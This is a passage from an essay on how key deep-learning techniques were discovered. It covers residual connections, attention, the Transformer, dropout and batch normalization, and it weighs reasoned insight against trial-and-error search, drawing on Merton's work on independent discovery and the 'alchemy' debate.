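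Another line of work changes the plain residual network, in which every layer receives the sum of all earlier outputs, each with a weight of 1. Chen (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, presented work by the team behind the Kimi models in which each layer learns how much weight to give each earlier output. A test model with 48 billion parameters improved on every task the team evaluated. Raschka, in *Attention Residuals*, describes the gains as consistent but modest and puts the training overhead at about 4%. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a variant with less overhead, which keeps ordinary addition within blocks of eight layers and learns weights only between blocks.

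As of late 2026, the plain path is still the usual baseline, but several leading open models have moved beyond it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their architectures to tell whether their models have too. The principle behind the plain path has lasted better than its exact form. Unconstrained hyper-connections had problems when they broke the identity path, and Tencent's version restores that path in every stream.

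### The four tests

The number of candidates tried looks small. He and colleagues report three variants of the shortcut, which differed in whether none, some or all of the shortcuts had learned weights. The errors at 34 layers were 25.03%, 24.52% and 24.19%, and the team mostly kept the unweighted form because it took less computation. They also saw no advantage from a residual group of only one layer. Any earlier failures are unrecorded. Other groups had tried to solve the same problem with special starting weights, training in stages and extra loss functions partway up the network, so the field tried considerably more than the paper lists.

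Both 2015 teams had a specific reason for their choice. Srivastava and colleagues adapted their gates from the LSTM, along with the practice of initializing them so that most of the signal passes through. Kaiming He and colleagues reasoned from the solution that deep plain networks should have found. Their paper appeared after the experiments, so it cannot prove that the argument came first. But the problem the argument addresses had already been documented, and the argument supports the identity path specifically, rather than shortcuts in general.

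Later experiments partly supported this reasoning. If layers make small corrections, removing one should do little harm. Greff and colleagues cite a study in which deleting almost any layer of a trained residual network had only a minor effect, while deleting one from a plain 15-layer network raised the error to around 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Kaiming He and colleagues also found that residual layers produced smaller outputs than plain ones. But the reason plain networks fail at depth remained unsettled. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, a 2018 conference paper, called a fully satisfactory explanation "elusive" and proposed one.

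It is harder to say whether the two teams made their discoveries independently. The Microsoft team knew of *Highway Networks* by December 2015, because their paper cites it, but no public record shows how far they had got in May. Even if they borrowed from it, someone else would probably have found a similar method before long, since the LSTM had been in print for eighteen years and several groups were working on deeper networks.

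Residual connections therefore belong near the insight end of the scale. Reasoning narrowed the choice to a few candidates, and much of the knowledge behind that reasoning was already available in work on recurrent networks.

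## Attention, the Transformer and independent discovery

Residual connections drew on an idea published in 1991. A relative of attention is just as old, but Dzmitry Bahdanau, who made attention work for translation in 2014, does not seem to have known of it. In December 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published an email in which Bahdanau described inventing attention as an intern in Yoshua Bengio's lab in Montréal. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* quotes the email and adds Bengio's account.

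### From cursors to attention

Bahdanau joined Kyunghyun Cho's machine translation project, which used an encoder-decoder that compressed a whole sentence into one vector. Bahdanau doubted that a vector could represent a sequence of words. After earning an offer of a PhD place through months of coding and debugging, Bahdanau looked for a way around this bottleneck.

The first design had two "cursors", one moving through the source sentence and the other through the translation. It drew on the RNN Transducer, an earlier network by Alex Graves, but the design suited translation poorly and was too complicated to build before Bahdanau's internship ended. A simpler version, which moved both cursors in step, worked, but Bahdanau found it inelegant, and it did not account for differences in word order between languages.

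Then Bahdanau remembered how his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts when he did English translation exercises at school. He thought the decoder might be able to learn where to put the cursor. According to the email, this "worked great from the very first try". The group hurried to publish because it knew that Ilya Sutskever's team at Google was somewhat ahead, with a giant network running on eight GPUs, while Bahdanau's ran on one.

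Bengio gives a similar account but names different sources. The lab knew of work on image recognition, such as a 2010 paper by Hugo Larochelle and Geoffrey Hinton, in which a network attended to different parts of a picture. Bengio compares the old encoder-decoder to someone who reads a whole book in French and then writes the English version from memory, whereas a human translator looks back at the French for each new word.

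Both accounts were given long after the event and may contain errors. Bahdanau recalled that Bengio had added the word "attention" to the paper's conclusion, but Turing Post found it in the description of the decoder. The paper itself supports the main point. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) blamed the fixed-length vector for poor results on long sentences and cited an earlier study from the same lab that had measured the decline.

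### A weighted average

With attention, the encoder keeps a separate vector $h_j$ for each source word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder gives every source word a score $s_j$, using a small network trained along with the rest. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j.$$

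The decoder then uses the weighted average $c$ to choose the next word.

In one of the paper's examples, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne" in French. The numbers below are invented, and each vector has only one entry to keep the arithmetic short.

| Source word | $h_j$ | Score for "zone" | Weight | Score for "économique" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 10 | 0 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.042 |
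| Economic | 20 | 1 | 0.114 | 3 | 0.844 |
| Area | 30 | 3 | 0.844 | 1 | 0.114 |

For "zone", the average is $0.042 \times 10 + 0.114 \times 20 + 0.844 \times 30 \approx 28.0$, close to the vector for "Area". For "économique", the average is about 20.7, close to the vector for "Economic".

If the decoder picked only the word with the highest score, backpropagation couldn't train the scoring. Raising the score for "Area" from 3 to 3.01 would leave the choice unchanged, so the gradient would be zero. With a weighted average, a small change in any score changes the result slightly, so the network can learn from it. Bengio gives this as the reason for making attention "soft".

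Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on the same data and the same model of GPU, for about 110 hours each. The plain network scored 17.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the one with attention scored 26.8 despite completing only half as many training updates. The plain network's translations became much worse as sentences grew longer, but with attention, quality held up even at 50 words or more. After longer training, the attention network reached 28.5, still well below the 33.3 of the statistical baseline that Google also used. On sentences without rare words, however, it slightly beat that baseline, by 36.2 to 35.6. In 2025, the machine learning conference ICLR named their paper runner-up for its Test of Time award, behind the paper on Adam.

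### Merton and the frequency of independent discovery

Bahdanau thinks the idea was inevitable once GPUs were fast enough. The sociologist Robert Merton made a similar argument about scientific discoveries in general. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he used the term "multiples" for discoveries that several scientists make independently. Multiples suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking at the problem. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 multiples in 1922.

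Merton had gone further in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, arguing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that the ones made only once are what need explaining. On this view, a genius does alone what would otherwise take many scientists, and without that person the discovery would still be made, but later.

Examples show that independent discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers attempts to measure the rate. In structural biology, where a central database records finished work before publication, about 2.9% of protein structures had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar figure. If the chance that someone else publishes a given idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%, which makes most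 discoveries look far from inevitable.

The rate is higher for ideas whose importance is clear in advance, because more people work on them. At 10% a year, the chance of a 20-year wait falls to 12%. Clancy argues that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance is clear only in retrospect.

Attention addressed a recognized problem, translating long sentences, that several groups were working on. But Bahdanau admits he did not foresee that attention could become the core operation of a network, the use that made it famous. If a rival had solved the translation problem another way, this more general use might have taken longer to appear.

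### Graves, Weston and the fast-weight dispute

Two systems similar to Bahdanau's appeared in October 2014, the month after his paper. Neither is a clear case of independent discovery, though they are the usual evidence that attention was discovered more than once.

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave a network an external memory so that it could learn simple procedures such as copying and sorting. The network reads the memory by averaging its contents, with softmax weights based on similarity. This is essentially Bahdanau's formula, used for a quite different purpose. But the DeepMind team cited Bahdanau's paper as a precursor, so it knew of the work before publishing.

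Graves also had a version of the idea before Montréal did. The handwriting generator in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) used a "soft window", a weighted view of the text it was writing. The window could only move forward, which suits handwriting but not translation. Bahdanau and colleagues discussed that limitation, and the cursor designs already used ideas from another of Graves's networks. Montréal and DeepMind were therefore developing partly shared ideas, so their work is weaker evidence of inevitability than it would be if the two groups had started with nothing in common.

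The other system was Memory Networks, by Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook. As *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) describes it, the original version retrieved the memory that scored highest against the question, then a second that scored highest against the question and the first memory together. It did not use a weighted average, and it needed training data labeled with the memories that supported each answer. According to *Working Memory Networks* (2018), a 2015 successor replaced the hard choice with a soft one, which removed the need for those labels.

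After Karpathy's post, Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that fast-weight networks from 1991 and 1992 had come first. In a fast-weight system, one network learns by gradient descent to change another network's weights as input arrives, whereas an ordinary network's weights stay fixed after training.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed how close this is to attention. Suppose each word has a key $k$, which the network uses for matching, and a value $v$, which holds the content. A query $q$ represents what the network is looking for. If the raw scores serve as weights, without a softmax, then for two words the output is

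$$y = v_1(k_1 q) + v_2(k_2 q) = (v_1 k_1 + v_2 k_2)\,q.$$

The expression in the last brackets is a fast weight, and each new word adds its own $vk$ to it. With keys 1 and 2, values 10 and 20, and a query of 3, attention gives $10 \times 3 + 20 \times 6 = 150$. The fast weight is $10 + 40 = 50$, and multiplying it by the query also gives $50 \times 3 = 150$.

The equivalence is exact only for "linear" attention, a family of variants that need less computation and were proposed years after 2014. Bahdanau's version and the Transformer both use softmax, which breaks the equivalence because $e^{kq}$ does not split into one factor for the key and another for the query. A network with softmax attention has to store every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. A fast-weight memory has a fixed size, and Schlag and colleagues show that items start to interfere with each other once it holds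 more of them than the keys have dimensions.

Turing Post notes that the word "attention" never appears in the 1992 paper that Schmidhuber cited, but Schlag and colleagues point to a 1993 paper by Schmidhuber that discusses "internal spotlights of attention". Turing Post concludes that Schmidhuber had very similar ideas early on but did not make them work, and it found no evidence that these ideas influenced Bahdanau.

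Schmidhuber therefore has a good claim to having first described a close relative of attention, and the Montréal group to having built the first version that worked in translation. There is no sign that his work on fast weights influenced theirs, so it is also the best evidence that attention was discovered independently more than once. But the two discoveries are more than twenty years apart, and Bahdanau attributes gaps of that kind to hardware.

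### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had backpropagation and most of the other components by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications these networks need. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

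Attention fits this pattern in part. Bahdanau's network needed about 110 hours on one GPU, so a machine 100 times slower would have taken 15 months. Attention also fixed a fault in neural translation systems that nobody could have noticed before those systems existed. The first modern one dates from 2013. Once the hardware and the problem both existed, the solution took about a year, as Bahdanau's view would predict.

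Fast GPUs were necessary, but not all the experts who had them arrived at attention. Google's team had the same kind of network as Bahdanau's and eight times as many GPUs, and it chose to reverse the source sentence and train a larger model. A single network trained this way scored 30.6 without attention, above Bahdanau's 28.5. Bahdanau also co-wrote a 2014 paper that tried to help with long sentences by cutting them into segments.

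Another difficulty with any claim of inevitability is that people make it after the idea has succeeded. Merton acknowledged that historians ordinarily know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed. Hooker also admits that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. If GPUs had made another equally good method possible in 2014 and nobody had thought of it, there would be no record of the failure.

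Graves had a soft window in 2013 and a general weighted read by October 2014, so someone would probably have applied the idea to translation within a year or two without Bahdanau. We can infer little from this about how long the next step would have taken.

### The Transformer

In 2014 attention was an addition to a recurrent network, which must process one word before starting the next. This wastes a GPU's ability to do many calculations at once. In 2017 eight researchers at Google removed the recurrence, kept the attention, and named the result the Transformer (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, *Attention Is All You Need*).

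Its central operation is self-attention, in which each word takes a weighted average over the words of its own sentence. The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values for the whole sentence stacked in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the calculation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

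where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key.

The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is the "scaled" part of scaled dot-product attention. A score is the sum of $d_k$ products, so longer keys produce larger scores. With 64 entries, scores typically lie about 8 away from zero. A word that scores 8 more than another gets $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$ times the weight, which leaves almost no gradient for the rest. Dividing by 8 cuts the ratio to about 2.7. The team had reason to suspect this problem because, in another group's earlier large comparison of translation networks, unscaled dot products had done worse than Bahdanau's scoring method when the keys were long.

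A single weighted average can blur together information that should stay separate. Multi-head attention therefore runs eight smaller attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. In the trained model, some heads connected the verb "making" with the distant words "more difficult", while others connected "its" with the noun it referred to. Each head works with 64 numbers instead of 512, so eight heads take about as much computing as one full-sized head.

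Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. Most of the remaining parts already existed, including the encoder-decoder layout, residual connections, dropout and Adam. The team also cited several earlier uses of self-attention and claimed only that their model was the first of its kind to rely on it entirely.

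"Attention Is All You Need" gave two main reasons for expecting self-attention to work without recurrence. A layer can process all positions at the same time, and any two words are one step apart, whereas in a recurrent network a signal between words 50 places apart has to survive 50 steps. Self-attention also takes fewer operations for ordinary sentences. The number grows as $n^2 d$ for a sentence of $n$ words with vectors of length $d$, compared with $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer. With 30 words and vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention needs about 17 times fewer operations, but it needs more than a recurrent layer when the text is longer than $d$ words.

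On English-to-German translation, the standard Transformer scored 27.3 BLEU after 12 hours of training on eight GPUs. The best earlier result, 26.4, came from several networks working together and took 23 times as many FLOPs. A larger Transformer reached 28.4 after three and a half days. Later work found that the Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grows with scale.

The Transformer could be called another winner of the hardware lottery, since its layers consist mostly of matrix multiplications, though this was not only luck, because the team aimed for a good fit. It preferred dot products to Bahdanau's scoring network partly because GPUs compute them much faster. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for Transformers could hold back alternatives, such as text diffusion models, that might prove better in the long run.

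### What the team argued and what it tuned

The Transformer's creators recall reaching its central idea through reasoning. According to NVIDIA, which hosted seven of the eight on a panel in 2024, they set out to overcome the limits of recurrent networks. The Financial Times article *Transformers: the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution* reports that three of them thought reading a whole sentence at once would be faster and more accurate, and that their early English-German prototypes worked. Noam Shazeer overheard them in a hallway. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, he remembers the proposal as "Let's replace LSTMs with attention" and the reply as "Heck yeah!"

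A footnote to the paper records who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position representation. Niki Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants", and Llion Jones tried others. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on new software that made the experiments much faster.

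The paper's ablations give some idea of how much the tuning helped. The standard model scored 25.8 on the team's development data.

| Change to the standard model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 1 full-sized head in place of 8 | 24.9 |
| 4 heads | 25.5 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 entries in place of 64 | 25.1 |
| 2 layers in place of 6 | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Learned position signals in place of sines and cosines | 25.7 |
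| More than three times as many weights, trained for longer | 26.4 |

Dropout, an older technique, mattered more than having several attention heads. The team chose sine waves for the position signal because they might help with sentences longer than any in training. The experiments did not test this, and the team reported only that sine waves and a learned position signal did almost equally well.

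None of the ablations restores recurrence, so the evidence for the paper's main claim is the comparison with other groups' systems, which differed in many other ways too. The standard Transformer beat the best earlier single network by 1.3 points on the test set, while using only one attention head lowered its score by 0.9 points on the development data. Although these figures come from different data, they suggest that an untuned Transformer might only have matched the earlier systems in quality. It would still have trained much faster.

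### Applying the four tests

| Test | Attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried | Three designs by Bahdanau; sentence splitting by a group that included Bahdanau; reversal by Google | "Countless" variants, with no published total |
| Reason before the test | The fixed vector loses information from long sentences | Parallel training and short paths between words |
| Reason upheld | Yes, on sentences of 50 words or more | Yes for speed; less directly for short paths |
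| Independent discovery | Fast weights, in a linear form; Graves's work overlaps | Rivals had the same goal but used convolutions |

Attention belongs near the insight end of the scale because the lab had measured the problem before Bahdanau fixed it, and the fix addressed that problem specifically. Attention's success on the first try is weaker evidence of insight than it sounds, because two other designs came before it.

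The Transformer's central idea came from insight, and its details came from search. The idea was to use attention without recurrence. This was less of a gamble than it looks, because Uszkoreit had co-written a 2016 paper that did the same to compare sentences. Other groups also wanted to avoid step-by-step processing. Two of the systems that Vaswani and colleagues compared theirs with, ByteNet and ConvS2S, used convolutions instead. Convolutions combine neighboring words, so distant words are still several steps apart. In 2017, other groups were therefore pursuing the same goal but had not arrived at the Transformer's solution. Bahdanau had not thought of it either, though he had worked on attention for longer than almost anyone. When he saw the paper, he told labmates that recurrent networks were dead.

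Later research partly supports the reasoning behind multiple heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) found that heads do specialize, as the team had hoped, but that a few specialized heads contribute most of the performance and the rest can mostly be removed with little loss. The team chose eight heads after trying several values, and the new software made each trial quicker. In the cost formula $c/p$, the argument for dropping recurrence raised the hit rate $p$, while Kaiser and Gomez's programming lowered the cost $c$ of testing everything else.

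## Dropout, batch normalization and doubtful explanations

Later experiments mostly supported the reasons for trying attention and for removing recurrence. Dropout and batch normalization are harder to judge. Geoffrey Hinton has traced dropout to a visit to the bank and a talk about sexual reproduction. Batch normalization came with a more technical explanation, which experiments contradicted three years later. Both techniques worked, so it is unclear whether a discovery counts as insight when the reason behind it was wrong.

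### Dropout as an average of many networks

Dropout reduces overfitting. For each training example, it randomly switches off about half of the neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. After training, all the neurons stay on, so researchers halve their outgoing weights to compensate for having about twice as many active.

Suppose two hidden neurons feed an output neuron that simply adds up what it receives, and they contribute 4 and 6. Dropout can produce four different networks:

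| Neurons switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| Both | 10 |
| First only | 4 |
| Second only | 6 |
| Neither | 0 |

The average output is 5. The full network with halved weights gives $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 6 = 5$, so one calculation replaces four. With $n$ hidden neurons there are $2^n$ possible networks, which is more than a million for $n = 20$. Researchers already knew that averaging several networks improves accuracy, but training each one separately takes a lot of compute. With dropout, the networks share their weights and train together. In deep networks, halving the weights only approximates the average, but it works well in practice.

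Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, reported lower error rates on five quite different tasks:

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Speech (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet, 2010 version) | 48.6% | 42.4% |
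| News articles (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

Some of these comparisons are biased in favor of dropout. For speech and photographs, the group tried many architectures and kept the one that did best with dropout, which may not have been the best without it. On MNIST, the figure without dropout came from earlier published work, and the dropout network also had a cap on the size of its weights. The ImageNet result is still convincing, because the previous record was 45.7%.

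Two years later, *Dropout* (Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gave a fuller account. (A different Srivastava worked on highway networks.) On MNIST, dropout lowered the error from 1.60% to 1.35%. A different type of neuron, the cap on weights and a larger network together lowered it to 0.95%, a bigger reduction than the initial one from dropout. But dropout made the larger network usable, since a network with over 65 million weights would normally overfit badly on only 60,000 training images.

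### Bank tellers, sex and a failed test

When asked in a 2016 online discussion whether there had been an "aha" moment behind dropout, Hinton described three (quoted in the Korean blog post *제프리 힌튼*, 2016). In about 2004, the statistician Radford Neal suggested that the brain might be big because it learns many models at once. Hinton realized that each model could be a different subset of the same neurons. Soon afterwards, Hinton noticed that the tellers at the bank kept changing, and guessed that this made it harder for employees to cooperate in fraud. Removing random neurons might likewise prevent "conspiracies", in which neurons fit the training examples only by relying on particular partners.

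Hinton tested the idea "rather sloppily" in 2004. It seemed no better than the usual method of keeping weights small, so he forgot about it. The third moment came in 2011, when the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou gave a talk in Toronto. Hinton understood him to say that sexual reproduction exists to break up sets of genes that work well only together. This was the same idea, and Hinton went back to it with his students and tried harder.

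The two papers partly support this story. The first thanks Neal for discussions but mentions Papadimitriou's theory only near the end, as an "intriguing similarity". The second presents the theory as a motivation and adds that ten conspiracies of five people each are probably more effective than one that needs fifty.

These analogies are not evidence that dropout works, but they did lead to a specific proposal. The failed test is more of a problem for the simple cost model, $E = c/p$, which assumes that a test always recognizes a method that works. If it does so only with probability $s$, and the researcher abandons every idea that fails, the expected cost becomes

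$$E = \frac{c}{ps}.$$

If careless tests miss half of the good ideas, a discovery takes twice as much work. Even a researcher with good taste can lose years this way. Hinton had the right idea in 2004 but did not get it to work until at least 2011.

### Hanson's stochastic delta rule

Stephen Hanson had published a related method, the stochastic delta rule, in 1990. It treats every weight as a random quantity with a mean and a standard deviation. A weight with a mean of 2 might take the value 2.3 on one example and 1.6 on the next. The gradient adjusts the mean, as in ordinary training. It also raises the standard deviation of weights that contribute to large errors, while a separate rule gradually shrinks all standard deviations toward zero. As a result, the weights that contribute to large errors keep varying while the others settle near their means.

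Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, calls dropout a variant of Hanson's stochastic delta rule and says that AlexNet used dropout without citing Hanson. Frazier-Logue and Hanson (2018) go further in *Dropout is a special case of the stochastic delta rule*. Both methods add noise during training and so sample from a huge number of networks that share weights. But the method in the dropout paper removes whole neurons, with all their connections, at random with a fixed probability. Hanson's rule draws each weight separately and changes the amount of noise as the network learns. Dropout is a special case only if the general method allows all these features to vary.

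Hanson's early results also concerned a different problem. On parity puzzles, which ask whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, the rule found a solution more than 99% of the time, while ordinary backpropagation got stuck in over half of its attempts. The rule made little difference on many practical tasks of the 1990s because they were too simple. In the 2018 experiments, a large network's error on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, was 19.79% with the rule and 23.91% with dropout. Frazier-Logue and Hanson adjusted the rule's settings for each network but used a single dropout rate, so the comparison may favor the rule.

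The Toronto group did not cite Hanson in 2012. In 2014 they named denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to repair corrupted inputs, as the earlier work they extended. It is unclear whether they knew of Hanson's rule at the time. Frazier-Logue and Hanson credit Hinton with suggesting one of its advantages, so he heard of it at some point, but they do not say when.

### Dropout when the training data do not repeat

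Hinton's group trained its MNIST networks for 3,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, which gave them ample opportunity to memorize the images. Language models, by contrast, have so much text available that even the largest typically use up their compute before seeing all of it once, according to *No Train No Gain* (2023). A model that sees each text only once has little chance to overfit, so dropout should be of little use.

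*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) tested this with a BERT model, which fills in missing words, and two models that predict the next word, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. Models trained without dropout had a lower loss, judged grammar better and answered questions better after further training. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also did harm. These models are small by current standards, but the result fits developers' earlier move away from dropout. Hinton's group used a dropout rate of 50% in 2012, BERT and GPT-2 used 10%, and the developers of LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta, reported none.

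This is good evidence for the basic explanation of dropout, because a method that works by preventing overfitting should stop helping when there is little overfitting to prevent. It also suggests that dropout might be worth using again when training data are repeated. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed keeping the dropout rate at zero for the first epoch and raising it as the data repeat.

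### Batch normalization and "internal covariate shift"

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google wanted to make deep networks train faster. Researchers had known since the 1990s that a network learns faster if its inputs have an average of zero and a similar spread. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reasoned that each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the same treatment should help throughout the network. For each neuron, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of its values over a batch of training examples and applied

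$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned.

If a neuron's values for four examples are 10, 10, 20 and 20, the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalized values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If a change in an earlier layer doubles the original values, the normalized values stay the same. The network can also undo the normalization by learning $\gamma = 5$ and $\beta = 15$, which restores the original values. After training, the network uses a fixed mean and standard deviation from the training data instead of the batch's, so the result for one image does not depend on the others in the batch.

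Ioffe and Szegedy first calculated the normalization separately from gradient descent, and found that the model "blows up". Suppose a layer adds a learned number $b$ to its values and then subtracts their mean. Raising $b$ by 1 also raises the mean by 1, so the layer's output stays the same. If the gradient is calculated without including the change in the mean, gradient descent keeps raising $b$ without lowering the loss. They solved the problem by including the mean and variance in backpropagation.

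With batch normalization, one of the best image classifiers of the time reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps, partly because it could use a much higher learning rate. Several such networks combined left the correct label out of their top five guesses for 4.8% of ImageNet test images, a lower error rate than that of human raters.

The explanation is in the paper's subtitle, "Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift". Internal covariate shift is the change in the values inside a network as its weights change during training. When the early layers learn, the later layers receive different inputs and have to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy thought normalization sped up training by keeping these inputs more stable. Others soon treated this as established. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited them with identifying "an important problem"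 and proposed another method for solving it.

### The experiment that put the shift back

If batch normalization works by reducing the shift, adding shift should remove the benefit. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of an image-recognition network: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalization. The average and spread of the noise changed at every training step, so the later layers received less stable inputs than in the plain network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the plain one. The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

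Random noise may not be the kind of shift that Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind, so Santurkar and colleagues also defined shift as how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it update. Networks with batch normalization often had as much of this shift as those without it, or more. A simplified 25-layer network had almost no shift without batch normalization and a great deal with it, but the normalized version still trained far better.

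Their alternative explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that the gradient changes less from one point to the next. A simple loss shows why this helps. For $L = \frac{k}{2}w^2$, the gradient is $kw$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta k)\,w.$$

The number $k$ sets how quickly the gradient changes. If $\eta k$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training fails. With $k = 100$, the learning rate has to stay below 0.02, but with $k = 10$ it can be almost 0.2. Santurkar and colleagues found that the gradient changed much less quickly with batch normalization, especially early in training. They also proved that batch normalization makes the loss smoother under certain conditions. Other ways of normalizing had a similar effect and worked about as well, even though they made the shift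 larger.

The experiments refute the claim that batch normalization works by keeping the average and spread of each layer's inputs stable. However, they cover only a few fairly small networks, and they can't rule out every possible meaning of "internal covariate shift", which Ioffe and Szegedy never defined precisely enough to measure.

None of this harmed batch normalization's reputation. The machine learning conference ICML gave the paper that introduced it the Test of Time award in 2025 (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!*, 2025). De (2021), in *Normalizer-Free Networks*, noted that almost all of the best image networks since 2016 had combined batch normalization with residual connections, but presented a residual network that matched the best ImageNet results without batch normalization.

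### The "alchemy" dispute

Batch normalization was a prominent example in a dispute about machine learning as a whole. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a test-of-time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and Rahimi compared the field to alchemy in the acceptance talk. Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* summarizes the charge that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous way to choose between designs.

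Rahimi and Recht clarified their position a few days later in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They meant "alchemy" as a method that gets practical results, not as an insult, and they admired batch normalization. They objected to "trying things until they work" without running simple, controlled experiments to find out why. They also noted that researchers adjust their network designs until gradient descent or Adam can train them. A better training method may then look worse because the networks were chosen to suit the old one, so a search will reject some good candidates.

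In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun replied that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years for lack of theory, although the networks worked. This is a good argument against waiting for theory, but Rahimi and Recht had mainly asked for better experiments. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post sympathetic to both sides, also says that LeCun was partly answering points Rahimi had not made.

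Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, made the narrower criticism that papers often present speculation as explanation. Their first example was internal covariate shift, and they included some of their own work among the others. They praised the 2014 dropout paper for keeping its comparison with sexual reproduction in a separate section on motivation. They also cited a study of language models which found that the gains from several complicated new designs came from better tuning. With equal tuning, LSTMs almost unchanged since 1997 did best. In such cases the invention itself did not produce the improvement, which is a larger problem than a wrong explanation.

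### How a wrong reason can find the right candidate

An inventor whose explanation was wrong was not necessarily searching blindly, even though the alchemy charge suggests that much of the field's progress came from search. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 1,000 candidates work, and that a mistaken theory picks out 20 candidates, 4 of which work. The hit rate rises from 0.5% to 20%, and the average number of tests per success falls from 200 to 5. The saving is the same whether or not the theory correctly explains why those four work.

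Something like this seems to have happened with batch normalization. The theory of internal covariate shift was wrong or at least badly incomplete, but it came with a sound observation that networks learn faster when their inputs are normalized. That was a specific reason to try normalizing the inputs to the inner layers too. Several kinds of normalization work about as well, so the reasoning only had to lead to normalization of some kind.

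A wrong explanation does more damage after the discovery, when it can lead other researchers to work on a problem that hardly matters and leave them unable to predict when the method will stop helping. The explanation of dropout was good enough to predict that dropout would help little in single-epoch training.

On the four tests, dropout looks mostly like insight. If Hinton's memory is accurate, he had a specific reason for the idea years before the successful experiments, and the part about overfitting held up. The group tried various dropout rates, but almost all of them helped, so finding a good one took little searching. The large search over architectures improved the scores more than it shaped the idea. Hanson's earlier rule partly anticipated dropout, but it is uncertain whether the two were discovered independently.

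Batch normalization is somewhat closer to the middle of the scale. Ioffe and Szegedy report few failed versions, and they rejected a more thorough form of normalization because it required too much computation. Their main explanation failed the third test, though the observation behind it passed that test. Several other groups had already tried normalizing values inside networks, so someone else would probably have found a workable version fairly soon.

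## Adam, its successors and the recombination of known parts

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba made Adam by combining parts of existing methods, whereas dropout and batch normalization each came with a new idea about what goes wrong in training. Adam has been the usual way to train neural networks for most of the time since.

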